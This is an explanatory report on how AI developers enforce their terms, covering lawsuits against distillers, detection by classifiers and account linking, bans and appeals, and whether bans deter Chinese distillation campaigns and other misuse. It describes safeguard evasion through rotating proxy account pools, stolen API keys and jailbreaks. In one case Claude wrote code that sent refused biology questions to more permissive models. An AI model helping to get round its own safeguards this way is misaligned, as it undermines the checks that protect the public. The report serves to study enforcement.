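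A developer suing a rival over distillation would have more money at stake but similar trouble proving harm. Alsup held that X couldn't show an injury from the copying of posts it didn't own, and Henderson and Lemley expect a company that disclaims ownership of its output to face the same difficulty. The developer might point to customers it lost to the copied model, but it would have to separate the effect of its own answers from everything else that went into the rival's product. It could set a fixed sum in damages in its terms, but courts refuse to enforce such sums when they work as a penalty rather than a fair estimate of the loss.

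An injunction, a court order to stop, would often be more useful than damages, because disobeying one can lead to fines or jail for contempt of court, while ignoring a company's ban risks only another ban. But the company has to find the person first, and a judge will usually want evidence of harm that money can't repair. Amazon's evidence of such harm fell short in its case against Perplexity.

Negotiated contracts avoid many of these difficulties. Fastcase, a legal research company, licensed its data to Alexi, which used it in a generative AI product. Fastcase considered this a breach, ended the licence and sued. According to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight*, Alexi denied any wrongdoing and in December 2025 asked the court for an emergency order restoring the earlier arrangement. Fastcase knew whom to sue, had a signed agreement, and controlled data that Alexi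 wanted enough to go to court. Alsup expressly excluded such agreements from his ruling. An AI company's large business customers are in a similar position to Alexi, so the terms probably have more legal force against them than against anonymous users.

### Claims that don't depend on the contract

An AI company could add other claims, such as trespass to chattels, which X used against Bright Data over the strain on X's servers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court held that interference with property counts as trespass only if it damages the property or puts it out of use. Unwelcome messages that only distract their readers are not enough. An AI company could meet this test if a distiller's traffic slowed its service for other customers, but not if a group sent a few thousand ordinary prompts.

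Trade secret law protects a model's weights while the developer keeps them secret, but not the model's answers, which the developer sends to anyone who asks. State and federal trade secret laws also allow reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. Henderson and Lemley cite researchers who recovered the exact values of certain layers of a closed model through its public interface. The companies' terms forbid reverse engineering, but courts are divided on whether a contract can prohibit what trade secret law deliberately allows.

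A jailbreak gets around a technical barrier, but the DMCA's ban on circumvention protects only barriers around copyrighted works, and a model's answers are probably not copyrighted. Safeguards are also so brittle that a user can get past one by accident. The Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that bypassing a model's guardrails isn't circumvention, so it saw no need to grant AI researchers an exemption. A developer could argue that its guardrails protect copyrighted text stored inside the model, but that would again help the authors who are suing it. The claim wouldn't reach the disinformation group in any case, because the group bypassed nothing.

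Courts also tend to find that copyright law displaces unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims when the underlying complaint is about copying. A government agency could act instead of the company. In February 2025, Federal Trade Commissioner Holyoak said that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on AI outputs in breach of OpenAI's policies.

### Has any developer sued?

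Henderson and Lemley noted in 2025 that there were no reports of a model developer seeking damages or an injunction under its terms, and that was still true in late 2026. Microsoft's case against the network that abused its Azure service came closest, and it produced a court order. But the models were OpenAI's, and Microsoft mainly complained about stolen logins rather than broken terms.

Developers have had good reason to sue. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of harvesting Claude's answers to train their own models, and it listed breach of its terms among the wrongs. It alleged 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic called for coordinated action by the industry and policymakers (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI took a similar complaint to a committee of the House of Representatives. By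 April the two companies and Google were sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Bloomberg, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, 2026). *License to Distill*, by the investment firm Variant, examines the claims Anthropic might bring, but the lawsuit it discusses is hypothetical.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that cost explains AI companies' reluctance to sue, since these are some of the richest companies in the world. They think the companies fear the precedent. AI developers would make unsympathetic plaintiffs because they have scraped other people's websites, in some cases against those sites' terms. Losing on preemption would weaken a developer's own terms, but winning would give every website with a "do not train" clause a stronger case against it. Google may face the same choice over YouTube, since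 many companies had scraped the site and Google had not sued any of them.

If Anthropic sued a distiller, for example, the distiller could make the same copyright argument that Anthropic is making against Reddit's contract claim. The distiller would surely also mention that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries.

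AI companies also have more ordinary reasons not to sue. Closing an account costs almost nothing and takes effect at once. A developer in China may have little property that an American court can seize. A legal threat can work without a lawsuit, at least against a business that would rather comply than pay lawyers to win. Henderson and Lemley have seen AI companies make such threats, including against researchers whose published results they disliked.

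Developers' reluctance to sue may not last, because distillation costs them money. Henderson and Lemley expect market incentives to lead companies to enforce their bans on competition long before their bans on harmful use. The first developer to sue would then be asking a court to uphold its ban on competition, the term with the weakest legal footing, and a broad ruling against that term could also weaken the bans on fraud and disinformation.

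## How do AI companies find and ban misusers?

AI companies mainly use software to find misusers. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day, which is far more than its staff could investigate one by one. Human investigators concentrate on a small number of organised groups, and those are the cases companies write up for the public.

### Classifiers and hash matching

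According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company detects violations in real time with classifiers, which are Claude models prompted or trained to recognise a particular kind of violation. Several classifiers can check the same conversation simultaneously.

To find images of child sexual abuse, Anthropic also uses hash matching. It computes a short code, called a hash, from each uploaded image and compares it with the hashes in databases of known abuse images. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier that looks for images not yet in any database produced 2,018.

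Hash matching does little to detect most other misuse. A phishing email or a request for malware is usually new text, so the company has nothing to compare it with and must rely on a classifier's estimate of its purpose.

A classifier can't tell who is using an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They stole AI API keys during break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Closing the account behind a stolen key also cuts off the customer it was stolen from.

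### Linking accounts and following tips

An organised group normally uses several accounts, so investigators look for what the accounts have in common. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of accounts, likely from China, that the company banned. Users in the first cluster wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese but asked for comments in the voices of ordinary Americans complaining that data centres had raised their electricity bills. They reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. The comments appeared on X. One user uploaded a work report about running fake social media accounts without being caught.

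OpenAI used similar clues in a case from its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*. Users who claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy wrote in the simplified characters of mainland China and were mostly active during mainland office hours.

None of these signs proves much by itself, since millions of law-abiding people write Simplified Chinese and many use VPNs. The best evidence is a match between text that an account generated and text that later appeared under a false name. In another case from the February report, a user linked to the Russian propaganda network Rybar generated seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under six different accounts. Outside readers can check the tweets but not the prompts, so they have to trust OpenAI's account of what the user generated.

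Distillation campaigns also run through networks of fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*.

Some investigations start with a tip. A lead from Meta prompted OpenAI to look into an account that wrote pro-Russian articles for African news sites. According to *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's investigators draw on the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Tips are valuable because each company has only part of the evidence. An AI company has the drafts of a scam message, while a messaging service has records of which accounts sent it.

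### Two cases from OpenAI's 2026 reports

A tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to a scam network that very likely operated in or around Poipet, Cambodia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how users invented dating profiles and investment experts, translated messages to their targets, and made images of forged passports and legal notices. Some posed as police officers and told people to pay fines for crimes they hadn't committed. Others used ChatGPT for office work, such as keeping records of employees' debts and salary deductions. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, which suggests that some of the scammers were victims of trafficking.

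OpenAI banned the accounts, shared information with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the group to return. Based on the scammers' messages, it estimated that they may have contacted hundreds of people, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, but it couldn't verify the losses. OpenAI doesn't claim that the ban ended the scams. The group could no longer use those accounts for translation and forgery, but it still had its phones and staff. Sharing information with the authorities probably mattered more than the ban to anyone held in the compound against their will.

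The February report describes a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister. The plan included posting negative comments from fake accounts and emailing politicians while posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

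OpenAI's evidence came from documents the user pasted in, which described an operation with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on its own computers. Investigators searched for a hashtag mentioned in the status report and found it on X, YouTube and other sites. The posts had almost no audience. One YouTube video had four views, and the most popular image on Pixiv, an art site, had 108.

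OpenAI closed the account, but the operation had already shown it could manage without ChatGPT. The case was more useful as a source of intelligence, because the user had given OpenAI a description of the operation that an outsider would have struggled to get. The user still had access about two weeks after the refusal, so a refusal doesn't necessarily lead to a quick ban.

The same pattern appeared in a more successful operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026. Russian operators had set up a fake research centre to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an influence campaign spreads, and it was the first at that level that the company had disrupted. But *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the operators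 mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, produced much of the centre's published research. The ban therefore mainly disrupted the operation's internal reporting.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

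Individual cases can't show what banned users typically do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity, identified the attack techniques, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue security teams use to classify what attackers do. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

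Guru and colleagues then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up three components: the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply these factors, so a zero on one makes the whole score zero. They added them so that a user who had built working malware would still score points if nobody had used it yet. The score therefore measures how worrying a case looks rather than how likely an attack was to succeed.

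Most of the users wanted help preparing attacks. Claude helped 560 of them (67%) develop malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading between machines inside a network the attacker has already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique predicted risk as well. The scoring may partly explain this, because a user already inside a victim's network has a more obvious impact.

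Technical skill and the number of techniques were poor predictors of risk. The median account used 16 techniques. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 used 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, but received the maximum risk score of 100. Its members had built software that let Claude carry out much of the attack by itself. A company that looks only for heavy use or a wide range of suspicious requests could miss such a group. Anthropic says it has expanded its classifiers to catch the behaviour that distinguishes the highest-risk users. On its most capable models, it now also blocks some requests as they arrive, including requests to develop ransomware.

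The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for riskier work, but they accept that better detection may have contributed. The two explanations are hard to separate because the sample included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and Anthropic banned 2.14 million accounts in 2025 alone. Anthropic's staff also designed the score and based it partly on the company's own classifiers. The results are a good guide to what its investigators catch, but not to how common cyber misuse is or how much of it goes unnoticed.

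### Warnings, bans, appeals and referrals

Once a company has identified a violation, it chooses a penalty. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google normally warns people who misuse its Gemini models first, then disables only that service. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of the usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and breaking the terms of service as grounds for a ban. Someone who signs up from an unsupported location can therefore lose an account without asking Claude for anything harmful.

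A ban notice may explain very little. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) quotes a letter that a user in Georgia published, in which Anthropic's security team said its systems had "detected a large number of signals" that violated the usage policy, and that staff had reviewed them. The letter didn't identify the rule the user had broken. Companies have a reason to be vague, because a precise explanation would help a real misuser avoid detection next time. But a vague notice leaves an innocent user with nothing specific to dispute.

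To appeal an Anthropic ban, a person logs in to the banned account and fills in a form. Anthropic's Safeguards team, which also enforces the rules, then reviews the decision. Banned users can also log in to export their data.

Anthropic shares some findings with governments and other companies when it considers them relevant. Governments rarely ask it for data. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received two requests for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, and 20 for other records, covering 55 accounts. It provided data in response to nine of the 22 requests. It banned far more accounts in the same period than the requests covered, so losing the account was probably the only consequence for nearly all banned users.

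### Why the appeal figures are not error rates

Anthropic publishes its ban and appeal totals every six months. The last two columns of this table are calculated from its rounded figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
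| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The share of successful appeals doesn't measure the share of bans that were wrong, because people decide for themselves whether to appeal. A fraudster loses nothing by trying, and a wrongly banned user may switch to another chatbot instead. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese article whose headline calls the figures outrageous, treats the low success rate as a sign that appeals are almost useless. It assumes that most people who appeal are genuine heavy users, but Anthropic's figures don't show whether that is true.

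Dividing reversals by total bans has the opposite problem, because it counts every ban that nobody appealed as correct. Suppose that only one in ten wrongly banned users appealed in early 2026, and that reviewers recognised half of those mistakes. The 42,000 reversals would then imply 840,000 wrongful bans, or 7.4% of the total. The published numbers are equally consistent with a rate of 0.37%, which would be correct if every wronged user had appealed and reviewers had caught every mistake.

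Two other features of the data make the percentages harder to interpret. Anthropic counts accounts, not people, so one operator who creates thousands of fake accounts makes the error rate for everyone else look lower than it is. Reviewers may also decide an appeal in a later period than the one in which the user filed it.

To measure how many of its bans are wrong, a company would need to have someone who wasn't involved in the original decisions recheck a random sample of bans. This would not show how many misusers the company had failed to catch.

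The jump in 2026 is also difficult to explain. Bans rose almost eightfold in six months, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or restored large batches of accounts after finding a fault. The totals may also cover more kinds of violation. In August 2025 Anthropic described its enforcement as a response to violations of its usage policy, and by January 2026 it had added violations of its terms of service and supported regions policy. Anthropic doesn't break the totals down by reason, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 11.4 million accounts were banned for harmful use rather than for being in an unsupported region.

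### What other developers disclose

OpenAI's threat reports count networks instead of accounts. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a total of more than 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024. A network may be a handful of accounts or a large criminal business, so this number can't be compared with Anthropic's totals. OpenAI's reports contain material that outsiders can check, such as screenshots of posts and the names of fake institutes. Anthropic publishes case reports as well as totals, but it says the cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse.

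*Public Data. Public Sources*, from the campaign No AI Lockout, collects official figures on bans and appeals from several platforms and notes where they aren't directly comparable. The EU's Digital Services Act could eventually produce more uniform data, because it makes companies report on content moderation in a standard format. But Anthropic's report under the Act covers only some features of Claude.ai, and the company found that the format didn't always suit its service.

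### Complaints of wrongful bans

Companies have admitted mistakes that affected many users at once or attracted a lot of attention. On 5 June 2026, a fault at OpenAI suspended some users' accounts. The company restored them in under three hours and emailed the people affected, according to Pulsetic's copy of OpenAI's status notice, *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026).

Another complaint drew much more attention that November. A developer called Noah posted that Google had disabled his account while he was completing an identity check for Antigravity, its AI coding app. Millions of people saw the post, and many developers concluded that they could lose their email and photos by using Gemini. Google restored the account within a day and called the suspension "a mistake on our part". It blamed an automated system that looks for hijacked accounts and said the mistake had nothing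 to do with AI use. It also promised to let more users recover their accounts by text message. Sharma pointed out that Noah had a viral post and direct contact with someone at Google DeepMind, while most people have only the appeal form.

In October 2026, several Claude users said they had lost their accounts immediately after uploading Russian passports for an identity check. One was a paying subscriber who lived in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. The company's policy on supported regions doesn't mention nationality, according to Meduza. If the subscriber's account is accurate, Anthropic may have made a mistake, relied on other, undisclosed evidence, or applied an unpublished rule. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that Anthropic said only in general terms that it uses identity checks for security and compliance, and didn't publicly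 address these complaints. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* explains that a revised policy, which took effect on 12 November, excludes people and businesses in unsupported regions, as well as companies elsewhere that are controlled from those regions.

AI companies can ban a business customer's whole organisation. In a first-hand complaint from April 2026, *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a customer whose work involved agriculture said Anthropic had banned the entire company without explaining why. The writer wondered whether conversations about fertiliser had caused the ban, since fertiliser can be used to make explosives. The customer's separate API account kept working and was billed for renewal, but the company's administrators could no longer see its usage or billing because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. The writer contacted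 Anthropic through several channels but received no reply.

An OpenAI customer described similar trouble appealing in *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a post on the company's developer forum. The deactivation notice suggested contacting the help centre but had no appeal link, and the customer had emailed without getting a reply. Another forum member replied that the forum generally doesn't handle account problems.

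## Do bans deter misuse or move it elsewhere?

Bans interrupt misuse and make it harder, but there is little evidence that they deter determined offenders. The best evidence comes from the Chinese AI companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude. Anthropic banned accounts and publicly named three of the companies in February 2026, but by the summer it was counting far more exchanges from two of them. Bans may deter casual misusers more easily, but no company has published data that would show this.

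### What a ban can achieve

A ban deters misuse if the fear of it stops someone from trying, or from trying again. Criminologists usually expect deterrence to depend on how likely offenders are to be caught, how quickly the penalty follows and how much it hurts. AI companies can ban people quickly and in huge numbers, but losing an account hardly hurts someone who can open another. It does much more harm to a business that has built its products on a model. People also can't fear a penalty they don't know about, and since hardly anyone reads the terms, many users probably learn about bans only when they get a warning.

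Disruption, unlike deterrence, doesn't depend on anyone fearing a ban. When OpenAI banned the Cambodian scam network, the scammers lost accounts they were using for translation and forgery, whether or not other scammers heard about it.

Displacement means that the misuse continues through another account, provider or model. A ban can both disrupt and displace an operation, for example if a group loses a week's work and then moves to another company's chatbot. A ban that displaces misuse may still reduce harm if the replacement is a weaker model or a more expensive account.

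Distillation is the best-documented test of whether bans deter misuse or move it elsewhere, because it takes a very large number of exchanges, which companies can count. It is also a hard test for bans because the accused companies have money and engineers. They also have no legitimate accounts to lose, since Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China.

### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from industry partners that had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms. It hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

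The companies gained access through proxy services, which resell Claude and other American models. These services spread their traffic over many accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. The distillers also adapted quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

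In the following months Anthropic detected further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including all three that it had already named. The largest was by Alibaba. In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September Anthropic put the total for May to July at over 151 million. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned one, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other.

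Public accusation doesn't seem to have worked any better. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in February, then 12.1 million over 14 days in July. Moonshot's count rose from 3.4 million to 23 million between May and July. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic didn't say what dates the February counts covered and may have become better at spotting these companies. Even so, DeepSeek's July figure is 80 times its earlier one, so the accusation probably didn't deter it.

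Some companies also got Claude's answers without using their own accounts. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that had logged their users' conversations with Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect users' prompts and the models' responses. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers bought conversations harder to stop than direct attacks.

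In one case Anthropic describes, Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai) tried to distil the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, but gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Fable's technical safeguards, rather than a ban, caused this displacement.

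### The US advisory and the replies to it

The US government took up the companies' complaint in April 2026. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, doubted that the government's plan would scare the Chinese companies.

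On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They thought that the Chinese government probably knew about this and that distillation is the core of how these companies develop their models.

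Bans achieve so little because, by the agencies' account, the companies spread their requests over several providers and routes, including cloud services and firms that offer many models through one interface. When a provider blocks one route, software automatically switches to another. The agencies advised American companies to improve their detection, share information with each other and with cloud providers, and "subtly alter" the answers they give to suspected distillers.

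They also reported that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. If so, the safeguards that stopped Zhipu from distilling Fable's cybersecurity skills did not stop all distillation of the model.

Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, called the detail about each company unusually specific. Some of that detail is inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek took data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or got the period wrong. The advisory supports Anthropic's account, but it may rest partly on information from Anthropic and the other American companies, so it isn't clearly independent evidence.

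The accused companies have said very little. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story, and Alibaba didn't answer a request for comment in June from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime too.

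China's foreign ministry rejected the September advisory as unfounded accusations and smears. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed the country's AI progress to technological self-reliance. Stan (2026) pointed out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that she didn't address the allegations about particular companies or the description of how they disguised their requests. Silence isn't proof of guilt, and a company that expects more sanctions has good reasons to say nothing.

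Critics also object that American AI companies built their own models on other people's work. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes sceptical online commenters who brought up Anthropic's settlement with authors and Reddit's lawsuit over scraping. The objection has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place, and it doesn't excuse the fraudulent accounts and stolen credit cards that Anthropic says the proxy services used. But it does weaken public accusation as a penalty. An accusation of theft hurts a company only if its customers and partners care, and many people find it hard to sympathise with the accuser.

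### What a ban costs a distiller

A simple model helps explain why distillers keep going. If a replacement account costs c dollars and each account lasts n exchanges before Anthropic bans it, the distiller buys one new account every n exchanges. Bans therefore add c/n dollars to the cost of each exchange.

Anthropic's February totals of 16 million exchanges and 24,000 accounts work out to an n of roughly 670 exchanges per account. There is no reliable public figure for c, the cost of replacing an account. If it were $20, a number chosen for illustration, bans would add about 3 cents per exchange, and replacing all 24,000 accounts would cost $480,000. That is less than a tenth of the $5.6 million training cost DeepSeek publicly quoted, which the agencies consider misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

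Other campaigns give very different values of n. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Anthropic's approximate figures.

| Campaign (2026) | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account (n) | Added cost per exchange if c were $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | 24,000 | 16 million | 670 | 3 cents |
| Alibaba, April to June | 25,000 | 29 million | 1,160 | 1.7 cents |
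| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 1,500 | 400,000 | 270 | 7.5 cents |
| Moonshot, ten days of relayed customer requests | 5,380 | 300,000 | 56 | 36 cents |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | 2,800 | 0.7 cents |

These are averages over whatever period Anthropic observed, and Anthropic doesn't report how long a typical account lasted. If some accounts were still running when it counted, n is too low and bans hinder the distiller less than the table suggests. Moonshot's low figure covers only the requests it passed on from its own customers, and the same accounts may have carried other traffic.

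Banning accounts faster would lower n, but not by enough. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. At $20 an account, banning every account within a day would have added a little over 2 cents to the cost of each exchange. To add a dollar, Anthropic would have to ban each account after 20 exchanges, which would be very difficult because a single distillation prompt can look like an ordinary request for data analysis. The campaign becomes obvious only when similar prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

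The company could instead raise c, the cost of replacing an account. At 670 exchanges per account, a replacement would have to cost $670 to add a dollar to each exchange. Identity checks raise this cost because a distiller then needs a convincing identity as well as an email address and a payment card. Anthropic can now demand verification when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

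A provider can also make its model's transcripts less useful for training another model. Claude, for example, now gives a summary of its reasoning rather than the full text. Altering answers, as the agencies recommend, would have a similar effect. But the agencies also report that Chinese companies check the quality of the answers to detect such measures, and a customer the provider wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why.

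The model leaves out some of the damage a ban does. Engineers have to move their work to new accounts, and a company that loses all its accounts at once may have to stop for a while. This is one reason Anthropic tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation and act against them together. Alibaba's quick switch between pools suggests a well-prepared distiller can keep the delay short.

Distillers may also avoid paying the full price of a replacement account. Proxy services use stolen cards and API keys, so other people bear part of the cost, and the services can spread the rest over all their customers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot also secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as their own models' work, and saved exchanges for training. An exchange that also serves a paying customer is worth more, so a few extra cents are even less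 likely to discourage it.

### Do other misusers come back?

Fraudsters, hackers and propagandists need far fewer exchanges than distillers, so c/n may be higher for them. But each exchange may also be worth more. A scammer who makes thousands of dollars from one victim will not be deterred by having to pay $20, or even $670, for a new account.

The most detailed case of a banned operator returning involves a platform that gave life-science researchers covert access to Claude from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic discovered it after a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered under new identities. The developer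 then changed the platform to send more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code, because the developer had presented the change as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

Other offenders never depended on one provider. OpenAI observed in February 2026 that threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work. A Chinese studio that ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps used Claude for its invented personas, a smaller model to suggest replies for its workers, and another to produce pictures. The influence operation that tried to discredit Sanae Takaichi ran Chinese models on its own computers, so no American company could ban it from using them.

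Stolen keys also make bans less effective. A hacker who targeted European political parties in the spring of 2026 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, rotating between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. Closing one of those accounts only made the hacker switch to another key.

Failing to stop distillation could make it easier for other banned users to move their misuse elsewhere. Anthropic reports that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological and cyber abilities even if the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but if it is right, banned users could switch to a distilled model once its developer publishes it.

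Bans can also help by making later accounts easier to find. Anthropic found that an account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, shared proxies with a banned account farm. The account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. A network that reuses its infrastructure after a ban can therefore be traced, and has to pay for new infrastructure to avoid this.

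A ban can also help other companies. After closing the dating-app accounts, Anthropic notified the other AI developers whose models the studio had used, and gave Apple and Google details of how the apps had evaded their reviews. Losing access to Claude might only have led the studio to use another model for its personas, and the notice gave the other developers a chance to block it too.

People who can't get an account legitimately may also have to buy from criminals. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model, while its software stole their login details. Grey-market buyers therefore risk losing more than the price of an account, including those who only wanted a chatbot that wasn't available in their country.

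Displacement to a weaker model can also reduce harm. In May 2026, Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States using Claude to study how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block high-risk biology on its stronger models, so the researcher had used the older, less capable Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models had mostly provided clerical help. But as with Zhipu, safeguards caused the move, so the case shows little about what a ban alone would have done.

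OpenAI has found that most of the actors it catches use AI to speed up methods they already know, and that its models don't give them new offensive capabilities. Banning these users probably slows their operations somewhat without stopping them.

### Why the figures cannot settle the question

Companies can count only the misuse they detect. They miss people who read about bans and decide not to try, which makes bans look less effective than they are. They also miss banned users who return under a better disguise, which makes bans look more effective than they are. Nobody knows which error is larger.

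Ban totals are weak evidence of whether bans deter misuse. The almost eightfold rise in Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026 could even mean that bans were failing. If a proxy service replaces each banned account with a new one, and Anthropic then bans that one too, the total keeps rising while the number of offenders stays the same.

The two figures for Alibaba show the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Anthropic reported nearly 29 million exchanges for April to June and 151 million for May to July. Its published figures don't show whether the campaign accelerated or Anthropic traced more accounts to Alibaba after it wrote to the senators.

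There is also no comparison group. To measure the effect of a ban, a researcher would need to know what similar offenders did when nobody banned them, and companies can hardly leave a group of malware developers alone for an experiment. The case reports don't provide this comparison either, because Anthropic chooses its most notable and novel cases, and people who came back after a ban are more notable than people who gave up.

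Companies could study deterrence without tolerating serious harm. For minor violations, they could randomly assign some users a warning and others a short suspension, then compare how many offended again. They could check whether people banned by one provider soon appear at another, although they would have to protect innocent users' privacy. They could also track what proxy services charge for access. If bans make accounts harder to replace, grey-market prices should rise after a large wave of bans. Prices that barely moved would suggest that resellers had plenty of accounts in reserve.

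## Whom do the terms fail to bind?

Terms of service don't bind people who never accepted them, and they do little to restrain some who did. A person who gets a chatbot's answer secondhand from a user has no contract with the AI company. When someone runs a downloaded model, the company has no account to suspend. A powerful customer can refuse the company's limits and punish it for insisting on them, as the US Department of Defense did to Anthropic in 2026. The company can also change or waive its own rules.

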